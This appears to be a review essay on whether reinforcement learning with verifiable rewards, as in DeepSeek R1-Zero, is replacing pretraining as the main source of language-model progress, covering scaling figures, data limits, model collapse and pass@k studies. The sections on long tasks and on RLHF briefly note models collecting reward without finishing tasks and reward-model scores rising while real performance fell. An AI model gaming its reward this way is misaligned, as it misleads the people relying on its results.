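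The gains were modest. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, went from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH, a harder set. At 70 billion weights, the GSM8K score didn't change. At 405 billion, the MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 percent. Lambert and colleagues also found that models allowed to drift further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all their tests, even as they got better at the training problems. Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's made results noisier. It would have been hard to guess from these results in November 2024 how far the method could go, which DeepSeek later demonstrated.

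### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek built R1-Zero to see what reinforcement learning alone does to a base model. The fullest account is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature. The team started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights, and gave it no demonstrations before the reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model tries. This is close to Silver and Sutton's ceiling claim, although pretraining had already exposed the base model to a huge amount of human reasoning.

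The prompt asked the model only to reason before answering and to put the reasoning and the answer between separate markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts.

During training, R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the majority answer from many attempts raised the final score to 86.7 percent. Early commentary, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the first preprint's single-attempt figure of 71.0 percent, which still circulates. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent, while accuracy on the easy levels peaked early.

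Memorized test questions can't explain most of R1-Zero's gain. The model scored 88.1 percent on the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad, which is more recent than the base model's pretraining text. Its AIME score is weaker evidence because that text may have included the AIME questions. DeepSeek filtered out passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrases.

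Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though the training did not reward length. Answers in which the model checked its own work were presumably correct more often, so the updates made checking more likely. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

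Guo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they attribute the longer answers only to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that both the length and the score jumped at that point. The model developed the habit of checking without anyone demonstrating it during this training, but how far the habit could develop depended partly on a limit that people set.

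R1-Zero was not a usable product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer. It was also weak outside the subjects it had trained on. It scored 46.6 percent on a test of following precise instructions, and it won 24.7 percent of comparisons in which another model judged general replies.

DeepSeek's final recipe for R1 therefore brought human data back in. It had four stages:

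1. The team took thousands of R1-Zero's own correct solutions, had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style, had a language model imitate those rewrites, and had people check the results. They fine-tuned the base model on these.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with verifiers again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They collected about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions sampled from the stage-two model, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
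4. They finished with reinforcement learning that mixed verifiers with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The AIME score fell to 59.0 percent after the first stage, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples, then rose to 79.8 percent by the end. The win rate for general replies reached 87.6 percent. On the Chinese olympiad, the final model scored 78.8 percent, nearly ten points below R1-Zero, and it also scored a few points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. Human input therefore made the model far more useful but may have weakened its reasoning. DeepSeek also warns against reading too much into R1's vivid first-person reasoning, since the company designed that style to appeal to users.

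R1 influenced many other laboratories, partly because DeepSeek released its weights and training recipe. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential" on that year's work in reinforcement learning for language models.

### Tasks with many steps

R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Its training included little real software work because the tests took so long to run that they slowed the whole process. As a result, R1-Zero did only slightly better than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 on a benchmark of real software bugs, fixing 43.2 percent against V3's 42.0 percent.

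Later training let the model use tools in the middle of a rollout. In mathematics, it may write a short program, run it, read the output and carry on reasoning. *AgentMath* applies GRPO to whole trajectories of this sort, using the same normalised advantages. In software work, the model might open files, change a function, run the program, read the error message and try again, perhaps a hundred times, before a set of tests checks whether the bug is gone. The update normally adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, not those in the tool's output. In 2026, Agashe and colleagues listed tool use alongside mathematics and code as an area where RLVR had brought remarkable advances.

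Long tasks make the zero-signal problem worse. If a task takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish 7.7 percent of the time. Just under half of all groups of eight rollouts will then contain at least one success. At 100 steps, fewer than one group in twenty will. Models do recover from mistakes, which is one reason such training works at all. But the algorithm still applies a single score to everything the model did in an hour of work. Rewarding partial progress helps, though it also gives the model more ways to collect reward without finishing the task.

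### How RLVR differs from RLHF and self-play

RLVR and RLHF can use the same update rule, and R1's last stage used both kinds of reward in one run. The two methods differ in where the reward comes from, which affects how long training can safely continue. When DeepSeek trained against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. R1-Zero, by contrast, trained against verifiers for more than 10,000 steps and was still improving late in the run. However, RLHF can train a model on tasks that no verifier can check, such as writing a condolence letter.

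Self-play in games shares RLVR's objective reward but has two advantages over it. AlphaZero played against a copy of itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did, and every game was a new problem that nobody had to write. It also used search during training, looking ahead from each position with a network that estimated the chance of winning, which gave it far more to learn from than the final result of each game.

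An RLVR model trains on a list of problems that the laboratory supplies, about 80,000 reasoning problems in R1's case, rather than against an opponent. Once it solves a problem every time, it learns nothing more from that problem. In some areas, programs can generate unlimited new problems. Agashe and colleagues used generators for tasks such as sorting words and making 24 from four numbers. But a person has to write each generator, and the problems don't automatically get harder as the model improves.

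## Has improvement moved from human data to trial and error?

Web pages are almost free compared with the problems that people have to write for RLVR, and for years that made pretraining the cheapest way to improve a language model. Silver and Sutton claim that progress from pretraining is running out and that learning from a model's own attempts will more than replace it. Companies have published figures relevant to both claims, but each company chose which figures to release.

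"Plateau" has meant several things in this debate. Human text might run out, or it might last while each further unit of computation used to train on it brings a smaller improvement. Alternatively, pretraining might work as well as ever, but laboratories might leave it alone for a year or two because spending the money elsewhere brings larger gains. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside because in each one a laboratory releases a new model whose base is no bigger than the last.

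### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the stock of public human-written text comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared that stock with the growing size of training sets. A 2024 revision put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, after discounting for repetition and poor quality, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, the researchers expect training sets to match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers "overtrain", which means training a model on more text than is economical for its size.

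If training sets grow two and a half times a year, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of human text moves the date when that text runs out by only two and a half years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in early 2024. At that growth rate, training sets would reach 100 trillion tokens in 2026, 300 trillion in 2027 and 1,000 trillion in late 2028. A change in the growth rate matters more, and growth would slow if laboratories spent their money elsewhere.

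So the forecast period has only just begun, and nobody has shown that the text has run out. Sutton's claim in Shanghai that the method had reached its limit goes further than this estimate supports, unless he meant only text good enough to improve a strong model. He may be right about that text, because laboratories use the best sources first, and the last hundred trillion tokens of forum posts are surely worth less than the first hundred trillion. But the estimate leaves out private text such as company records, and Villalobos and colleagues suggest ways to continue once the public text is used up, including synthetic data and methods that learn more from the same text.

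### The reports of late 2024 and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar results for new models at Google and Anthropic. These reports relied on unnamed sources and contained no measurements that an outsider could check.

Ilya Sutskever shared this view. He co-founded OpenAI and led its research while bigger pretraining runs were producing the biggest gains, then left to start Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because there is only one internet, and he compared training data to fossil fuel. A year later, in an interview with Patel, he talked more about the returns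 from scaling than about the supply of data. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, said the field was returning to an age of research, and doubted that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform the results. His company has much less computing power than the largest laboratories and needs ideas to matter more than scale, so he too has an interest in this view.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes that pretraining computation grew about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and another tenfold with GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had the usual fine-tuning and RLHF but no reasoning training, so it comes closest to a public test of what more pretraining does by itself.

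Extra pretraining made GPT-4.5 better than GPT-4o, most clearly on factual knowledge. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 percent of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. It also solved 36.7 percent of the mathematics problems on AIME 2024, far more than GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, solved 87.3 percent at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

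OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, so all its gains for 18 months came from later stages of training. This is fairly strong evidence for the experience claim, since scores rose while pretraining stayed fixed, but it doesn't show what a larger base model would have done. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI had "pretraining problems" which it has since fixed, so the cause was presumably not a shortage of text.

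Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the pause to cheaper options that were temporarily available. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Returns are log-linear when each equal gain requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Reasoning training had started at such a small scale that multiplying it cost almost nothing. McGrew expected pretraining to become attractive again once scaling up reasoning training was no longer so cheap.

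### Pretraining speeds up again

Google was the first to report a gain, when Gemini 3 came out in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited a drastic jump to better pretraining and wrote that there were "no walls in sight", but he gave no figures.

A year later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average penalty per token that pretraining tries to reduce. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the models hadn't trained on. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then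 to 47 percent.

Most of that progress is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier pace and just under one at the later pace.

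Neither side's argument fully fits these figures. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a score close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Silver and Sutton were therefore right about OpenAI's base models when they wrote in April 2025 that progress from supervised learning was slowing, but wrong if they took the slowdown for a limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining had never stalled and was merely boring, while RLVR got the attention. That is a generous reading of three years with almost no improvement in scores, though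 Raschka may be right that pretraining could have improved more during them.

The graph may be misleading. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The new one packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat stretch looks flatter than it was. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the test set is small. The test set also consists entirely of code. Raschka mentions that laboratories are still working out how much code to include in the training mix, and adding more will lower a model's loss on code without necessarily improving it at anything else.

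The graph also doesn't show how much computation each model took, as Raschka regrets, so we can't tell from it whether each unit of computation now brings less improvement. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) has some relevant data. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, trained a series of base models, each apparently with about ten times more computation than the one before. Their losses on private code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte (a measure that allows comparison between different tokenizers). The last tenfold increase thus brought less than half the gain of the previous one. Each increase brings a smaller gain with a given recipe, but a better recipe reduces the computation needed at every step. Magic also reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the calculations, for roughly half a million dollars.

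The loss also can't fall to zero, since no model can predict every token of a program that someone else wrote, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach that limit, and each small drop to correspond to a larger gain in ability, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. If he is right, a slower fall in the loss wouldn't be good evidence for the plateau claim either.

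The figures don't separate training text written by people from text written by models. If the newer base models learned a good deal from text written by older models, human text could be as close to its limit as Sutton thinks while pretraining still speeds up. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computation, and only partly to automation.

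### Text that models write

Training on model-generated text can degrade a model. In July 2024 Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in Nature in which they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on the model's output instead of the articles, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A model produces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so the rare ones gradually disappear from the training data, and each version learns the previous one's mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse.

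Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that no laboratory throws away its human text. When they added each generation's output to the existing data, the models stopped getting steadily worse. They explain this with a simple regression model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds one unit of error to whatever it inherited, so ten generations make ten units. If the data accumulate, the tenth generation's output is only a tenth of the total. Its random error enters the result with a weight of 1/10 and contributes 1/100 of a unit, because this kind of error grows with the square of the weight. The total after any number of generations is then

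1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units. Dohmatob and colleagues replied in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in a similar theoretical setting, even a very small share of synthetic data can stop a growing training set from improving the model.

The two results are compatible because the error can stay bounded without shrinking, but a laboratory that wants a better model needs it to shrink. Neither analysis covers the case where someone selects the synthetic text, as DeepSeek did for R1. A verifier that discards wrong solutions adds information that the model didn't have, so the argument about inherited mistakes is much weaker in that case. However, according to the literature review in *EvoLM* (2025), synthetic data still show clear diminishing returns, with scaling patterns like those of human data.

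Verified solutions also make it harder to tell whether a gain came from pretraining or from experience. Suppose a laboratory runs RLVR, collects a trillion tokens of correct solutions, and pretrains its next base model on them. A critic of the experience claim could credit pretraining, since the model learned from the solutions through supervised learning, while Silver could credit experience, since the solutions came from trial and error. Sutton would presumably not credit experience, since he regards synthetic data as a mistake.

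### How much computation goes to trial and error

OpenAI hasn't published how much RL went into its models, but it did say that o3 used about ten times the training computation of o1. Ord's essay on RL scaling, described below, illustrates this with RL equal to 1 percent of pretraining for o1 and 10 percent for o3. These are guesses, though other observers also think RL used far less computation than pretraining at this point. The figure for R1-Zero is firmer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that its RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75 percent of its pretraining, which implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million.

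Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used a much larger share of its training computation for RL. A chart in the launch video suggested that xAI had used as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but not yet there. Sutskever told Patel a month later that, according to people on Twitter, laboratories already used more computation for RL than for pretraining.

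Few public figures are available for 2026. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model to produce Composer 1.5, using more computation for RL than had gone into pretraining the base. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, takes this as evidence that post-training now exceeds pretraining at the leading laboratories, but Cursor is not one of them, and a company that specialises a finished base model in code has good reason to spend heavily on RL. The general shift towards post-training is clear enough, however. Lambert (2026), first author of the Tülu 3 paper, said in November in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training is becoming unaffordable for most researchers, as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

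RL's share of training compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. To estimate what Chinese developers spend, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips perform 15 to 35 percent of their maximum calculations during pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent during RL, because most of an RL run consists of generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, a laboratory that splits its GPU-hours equally between the two does twice as many calculations in pretraining, so RL accounts for 50 percent of the GPU-hours but 33 percent of the calculations. Epoch AI also reports that final training runs make up less than half of developers' spending on research compute. The rest goes to experiments and other work that never becomes a released model, and no laboratory publishes how that spending divides between pretraining and RL. Silver and Sutton's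 sketch of the era of experience was about the field's total effort, which the best-known figures do not measure.

### What each increase buys

Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) gives the most pessimistic account of RL scaling. It starts from two graphs in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which plot AIME scores against the amount of RL and against reasoning time. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL needs a ten-thousandfold increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning time. A graph from the launch of o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a ten-thousandfold increase.

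RL nevertheless brought large gains for little added computation at first, because the laboratories had been using so little of it. The table takes pretraining as one unit of computation and multiplies the computation for RL by ten at each step. On Ord's reading, every step brings roughly the same gain, about 15 points on AIME in the middle of the range.

| RL computation | Total training computation | Increase in the total |
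|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1 percent to 10 percent of pretraining compute, which may resemble the step from o1 to o3, increases total training compute by 9 percent. A user could otherwise get the same gain only by using three times as many reasoning tokens on every request. Raising reinforcement learning compute from the same amount as pretraining to ten times as much gives the same gain but multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

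Ord also compares RL with pretraining. He combines his rule with estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining improves a model roughly as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning time, and concludes that the same increase in pretraining matches about a millionfold increase in RL. A tenfold increase in pretraining would then match a thousandfold increase in RL. Suppose that pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses 0.01. Multiplying RL by a thousand brings the total to 11 units, and multiplying pretraining by ten brings it to 10.01, so the two options use about the same compute. If RL starts at 0.0001 units, the thousandfold increase brings the total to only 1.1, against about 10 for the pretraining option. If RL starts at 1 unit, it brings the total to 1,001, against 11 for pretraining. On these numbers, a laboratory should scale RL first and return to pretraining when RL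 uses a noticeable share of the compute. McGrew predicted roughly this and, judging by its loss figures, OpenAI did it.

Ord's estimate of how much RL compute matches a given increase in pretraining is shaky. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes off a handful of points on unlabelled axes, and that algorithms have improved since o1. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with GRPO, although they used far less compute than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten needed, so RL would need a hundredfold increase in compute where Ord estimates ten-thousandfold. A tenfold increase in pretraining would then give the same gain as about a 32-fold increase in RL. The two increases would take equal extra compute when RL uses about 30 percent as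 much compute as pretraining, rather than about 1 percent. If RL and pretraining already use equal compute, as they apparently did for Grok 4, scaling pretraining would still take less compute for the same gain.

Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that, with pretraining stalled as well, developers might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. The second part of that conclusion now looks wrong, given pretraining's progress in 2026. A commenter's argument in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* holds up better. If part of the recent acceleration came from RL catching up with the scale of pretraining, that catch-up can happen only once, and it moves the longer trend forward by less than a year.

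RL can be expected to learn slowly for the computation it uses, because each attempt provides so little information. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, finding out whether one attempt was right provides 0.81 bits. In pretraining, at GPT-4's loss of 0.91, each token provides about 1.3 bits, so a text of 10,000 tokens provides about 13,000 bits, roughly 16,000 times as much as an attempt of the same length. This agrees with Ord's estimate that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per calculation as pretraining does. Much of what pretraining learns is useless, such as which of two synonyms a writer preferred, while the result of an attempt concerns exactly the ability the laboratory wants, but the gap is still enormous. Sutton's ideal agent wouldn't have this gap, because it learns mainly by predicting what it senses.

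### The ceiling of an RL run

Ord worked from other people's graphs, whereas Khatri and colleagues ran the experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every hundred steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept back, with 16 attempts at each. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

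C is the computation used so far, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

With B at 2, close to the value Khatri and colleagues found for their best recipe, the model has made 20 percent of its eventual gain at half of C_mid, 50 percent at C_mid, 80 percent at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times. Doubling again to eight times C_mid adds only 4 points. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

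The ceiling is weaker evidence against the experience claim than it appears, because the formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. More computation in these runs meant repeating the same problems, so the ceiling partly measures how much a model can learn from 52,000 problems. Silver and Sutton never claimed that an agent could learn forever from a small set of problems. The ceiling also moved when the researchers changed settings that have little to do with learning. Calculating the model's final outputs with more decimal places raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early training but led to a higher ceiling.

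The gains from RL seem limited to problems similar to those used in training. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics improved performance on mathematics at several levels of difficulty and made almost no difference elsewhere. Pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, as it did with GPT-4.5. It is therefore hard to say which kind of training contributes more overall, since the answer depends on whether one tests contest mathematics or knowledge of obscure facts.

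### Two kinds of training that depend on each other

Even on a single benchmark, it is hard to separate the causes of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which is based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent RL hasn't concentrated on that sort of task. If so, RL caused the acceleration, but only on the kinds of tasks that laboratories used it for.

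Ord's own analysis of o1 is less favorable to RL. RL noticeably improved performance at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times longer, which RL had taught the model to use productively. One could credit all of that gain to RL, since the base model wasted the extra length, or say that RL brought out an ability to reason step by step that the base model had already learned from human text. The second interpretation is close to Pachocki's view.

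A better base model also makes RL more productive, because fewer groups of attempts fail completely. If better pretraining raises the success rate on a set of problems from 1 to 5 percent, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success rises from 15 to 56 percent, so the same RL budget yields nearly four times as many groups the model can learn from. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied their recipe to a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which surpassed the small model's performance with one-sixth as much RL computation. Anyone who looked only at the final scores would have credited RL with a gain that came from pretraining.

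Trial and error probably also improves pretraining. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI said AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Those contributions came from models that had been through RL, so part of the pretraining progress of 2026 may be an indirect result of trial and error. Pachocki credits the mathematical breakthroughs to the new base model, because they began after an upgrade to log-perplexity of about 0.76. But as thezvi points out, everything at OpenAI was improving at the time, so the timing is weak evidence.

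The growth of RL has also required a lot of human work. Scale AI sells training data and services to companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), one of its managers says that more than half of its training work involved RL in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is limited support for the experience claim, because Scale AI's staff build the environments in which the models practise, such as an imitation banking website with nearly every step that a customer might take. Money has moved toward trial and error, but a good part of it still pays people to prepare what the models will experience.

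The most direct attempt to separate the effects of pretraining and RL uses chess, where a program can check every move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the amount of both and found that a model's loss after pretraining predicts how well it will play after RL. When more pretraining stops reducing the loss by much, more RL also brings smaller gains. Chess is a narrow test, and the result may not carry over to language models trained on the whole web. If it does, a laboratory can't make up for a plateau in pretraining just by shifting its budget to RL, and the faster pretraining progress of 2026 should make the next round of RL more effective.

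## What the training adds to what human text taught

In the chess experiments, a model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would play after RL. Some researchers go further and argue that RLVR teaches a language model nothing new. On this view, a reasoning model solves problems that its base model could already solve occasionally, and training only makes the successes more frequent. Most of a reasoning model's ability would then come from human data, and the millions of attempts would mainly bring out what the network had already learned from it. That would weaken Silver and Sutton's prediction that experience will produce abilities that human data can't.

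Other researchers have found problems that a model solves after RL and apparently couldn't solve before. Much of the disagreement is about what "couldn't" means. The usual way to settle it is to give the base model a very large number of attempts.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. For one problem, therefore,

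pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 5 percent of the time. After RL, the model solves one 90 percent of the time and the other only 0.1 percent of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% |
| 256 | 100% | 61% |

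On a single attempt, the RL model's success rate is nine times the base model's. More attempts help the RL model very little, because it solves one problem nearly every time and almost never solves the other. The base model is unreliable on both problems, so each extra attempt helps it, and it overtakes the RL model at some point between 8 and 16 attempts.

RLVR can produce this pattern because it maximises the average success rate. Raising the success rate from 5 to 90 percent on one problem adds 0.85 to the total reward, while a fall from 5 to 0.1 percent on the other subtracts only 0.049.

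Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one correct attempt in 16, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − C(15, 4)/C(16, 4), or 0.25.

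Pass@k is a weak measure of how useful a model is, because someone still has to find the right answer among 256 attempts. Guessing also raises the score. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23 percent chance of getting the right one at least once. With enough attempts, random typing would solve every problem, so pass@k is informative only when k is small enough to be practical.

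### The finding that base models catch up

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most of the mathematics models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion weights.

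The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, some RL models lost a large initial lead. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of that test's 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model also solved all but one of them.

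Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, with success rates under 5 percent. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the RL model to four of six. A model can hardly pass a full set of programming tests by luck.

Another experiment compared six RL algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter model. Before RL, the model solved 10.2 percent of a set of olympiad-style problems on a single attempt and 69.1 percent within 256 attempts. The algorithms raised the single-attempt score to between 23.8 and 28.1 percent, but the 256-attempt score stayed between 67.0 and 69.7 percent. The choice of algorithm made little difference, and even after RL the model solved fewer than half as many problems in one attempt as the base model did within 256.

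In these figures, the gap at 256 attempts was small. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six RL models were slightly ahead of the base model, so the paper's statement that base models win "consistently" with many attempts is a little too strong. Longer training made the pattern clearer. Between step 150 and step 450, the single-attempt score on the olympiad problems rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent.

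RL makes a model's answers less varied, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why the RL model trails the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the RL model's sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's, and it still trailed. They argue that the habits from pretraining both help and restrict the model. There are so many possible sequences of words that a model without those habits would almost never find a correct solution. But a model with them rarely tries anything outside them, and when it does, the result is usually nonsense that earns no reward.

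Yue and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. Its conclusion is narrower than its title suggests, since they write about "current" RLVR and leave open whether much larger runs would change the result. They take their finding as a reason to move closer to Silver and Sutton's era of experience, which they cite when they suggest, as one remedy, an agent that interacts with its environment over many turns.

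In one test, imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve. A small model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts each was allowed. But R1 had learned much of that reasoning through RL, so the small model was imitating the results of another model's trial and error.

### Gains from random rewards

Two months later, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a result that seemed to make the verifier almost irrelevant. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

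The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to the clip function in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, since any given step in a solution earns a reward as often as not. Clipping limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. If the model already writes a token 90 percent of the time, the token can become at most 1.11 times as likely, so an upward push never reaches the upper limit. A downward push loses its effect once the probability has fallen to 72 percent. Over many random pushes, the model's existing habits should therefore grow stronger.

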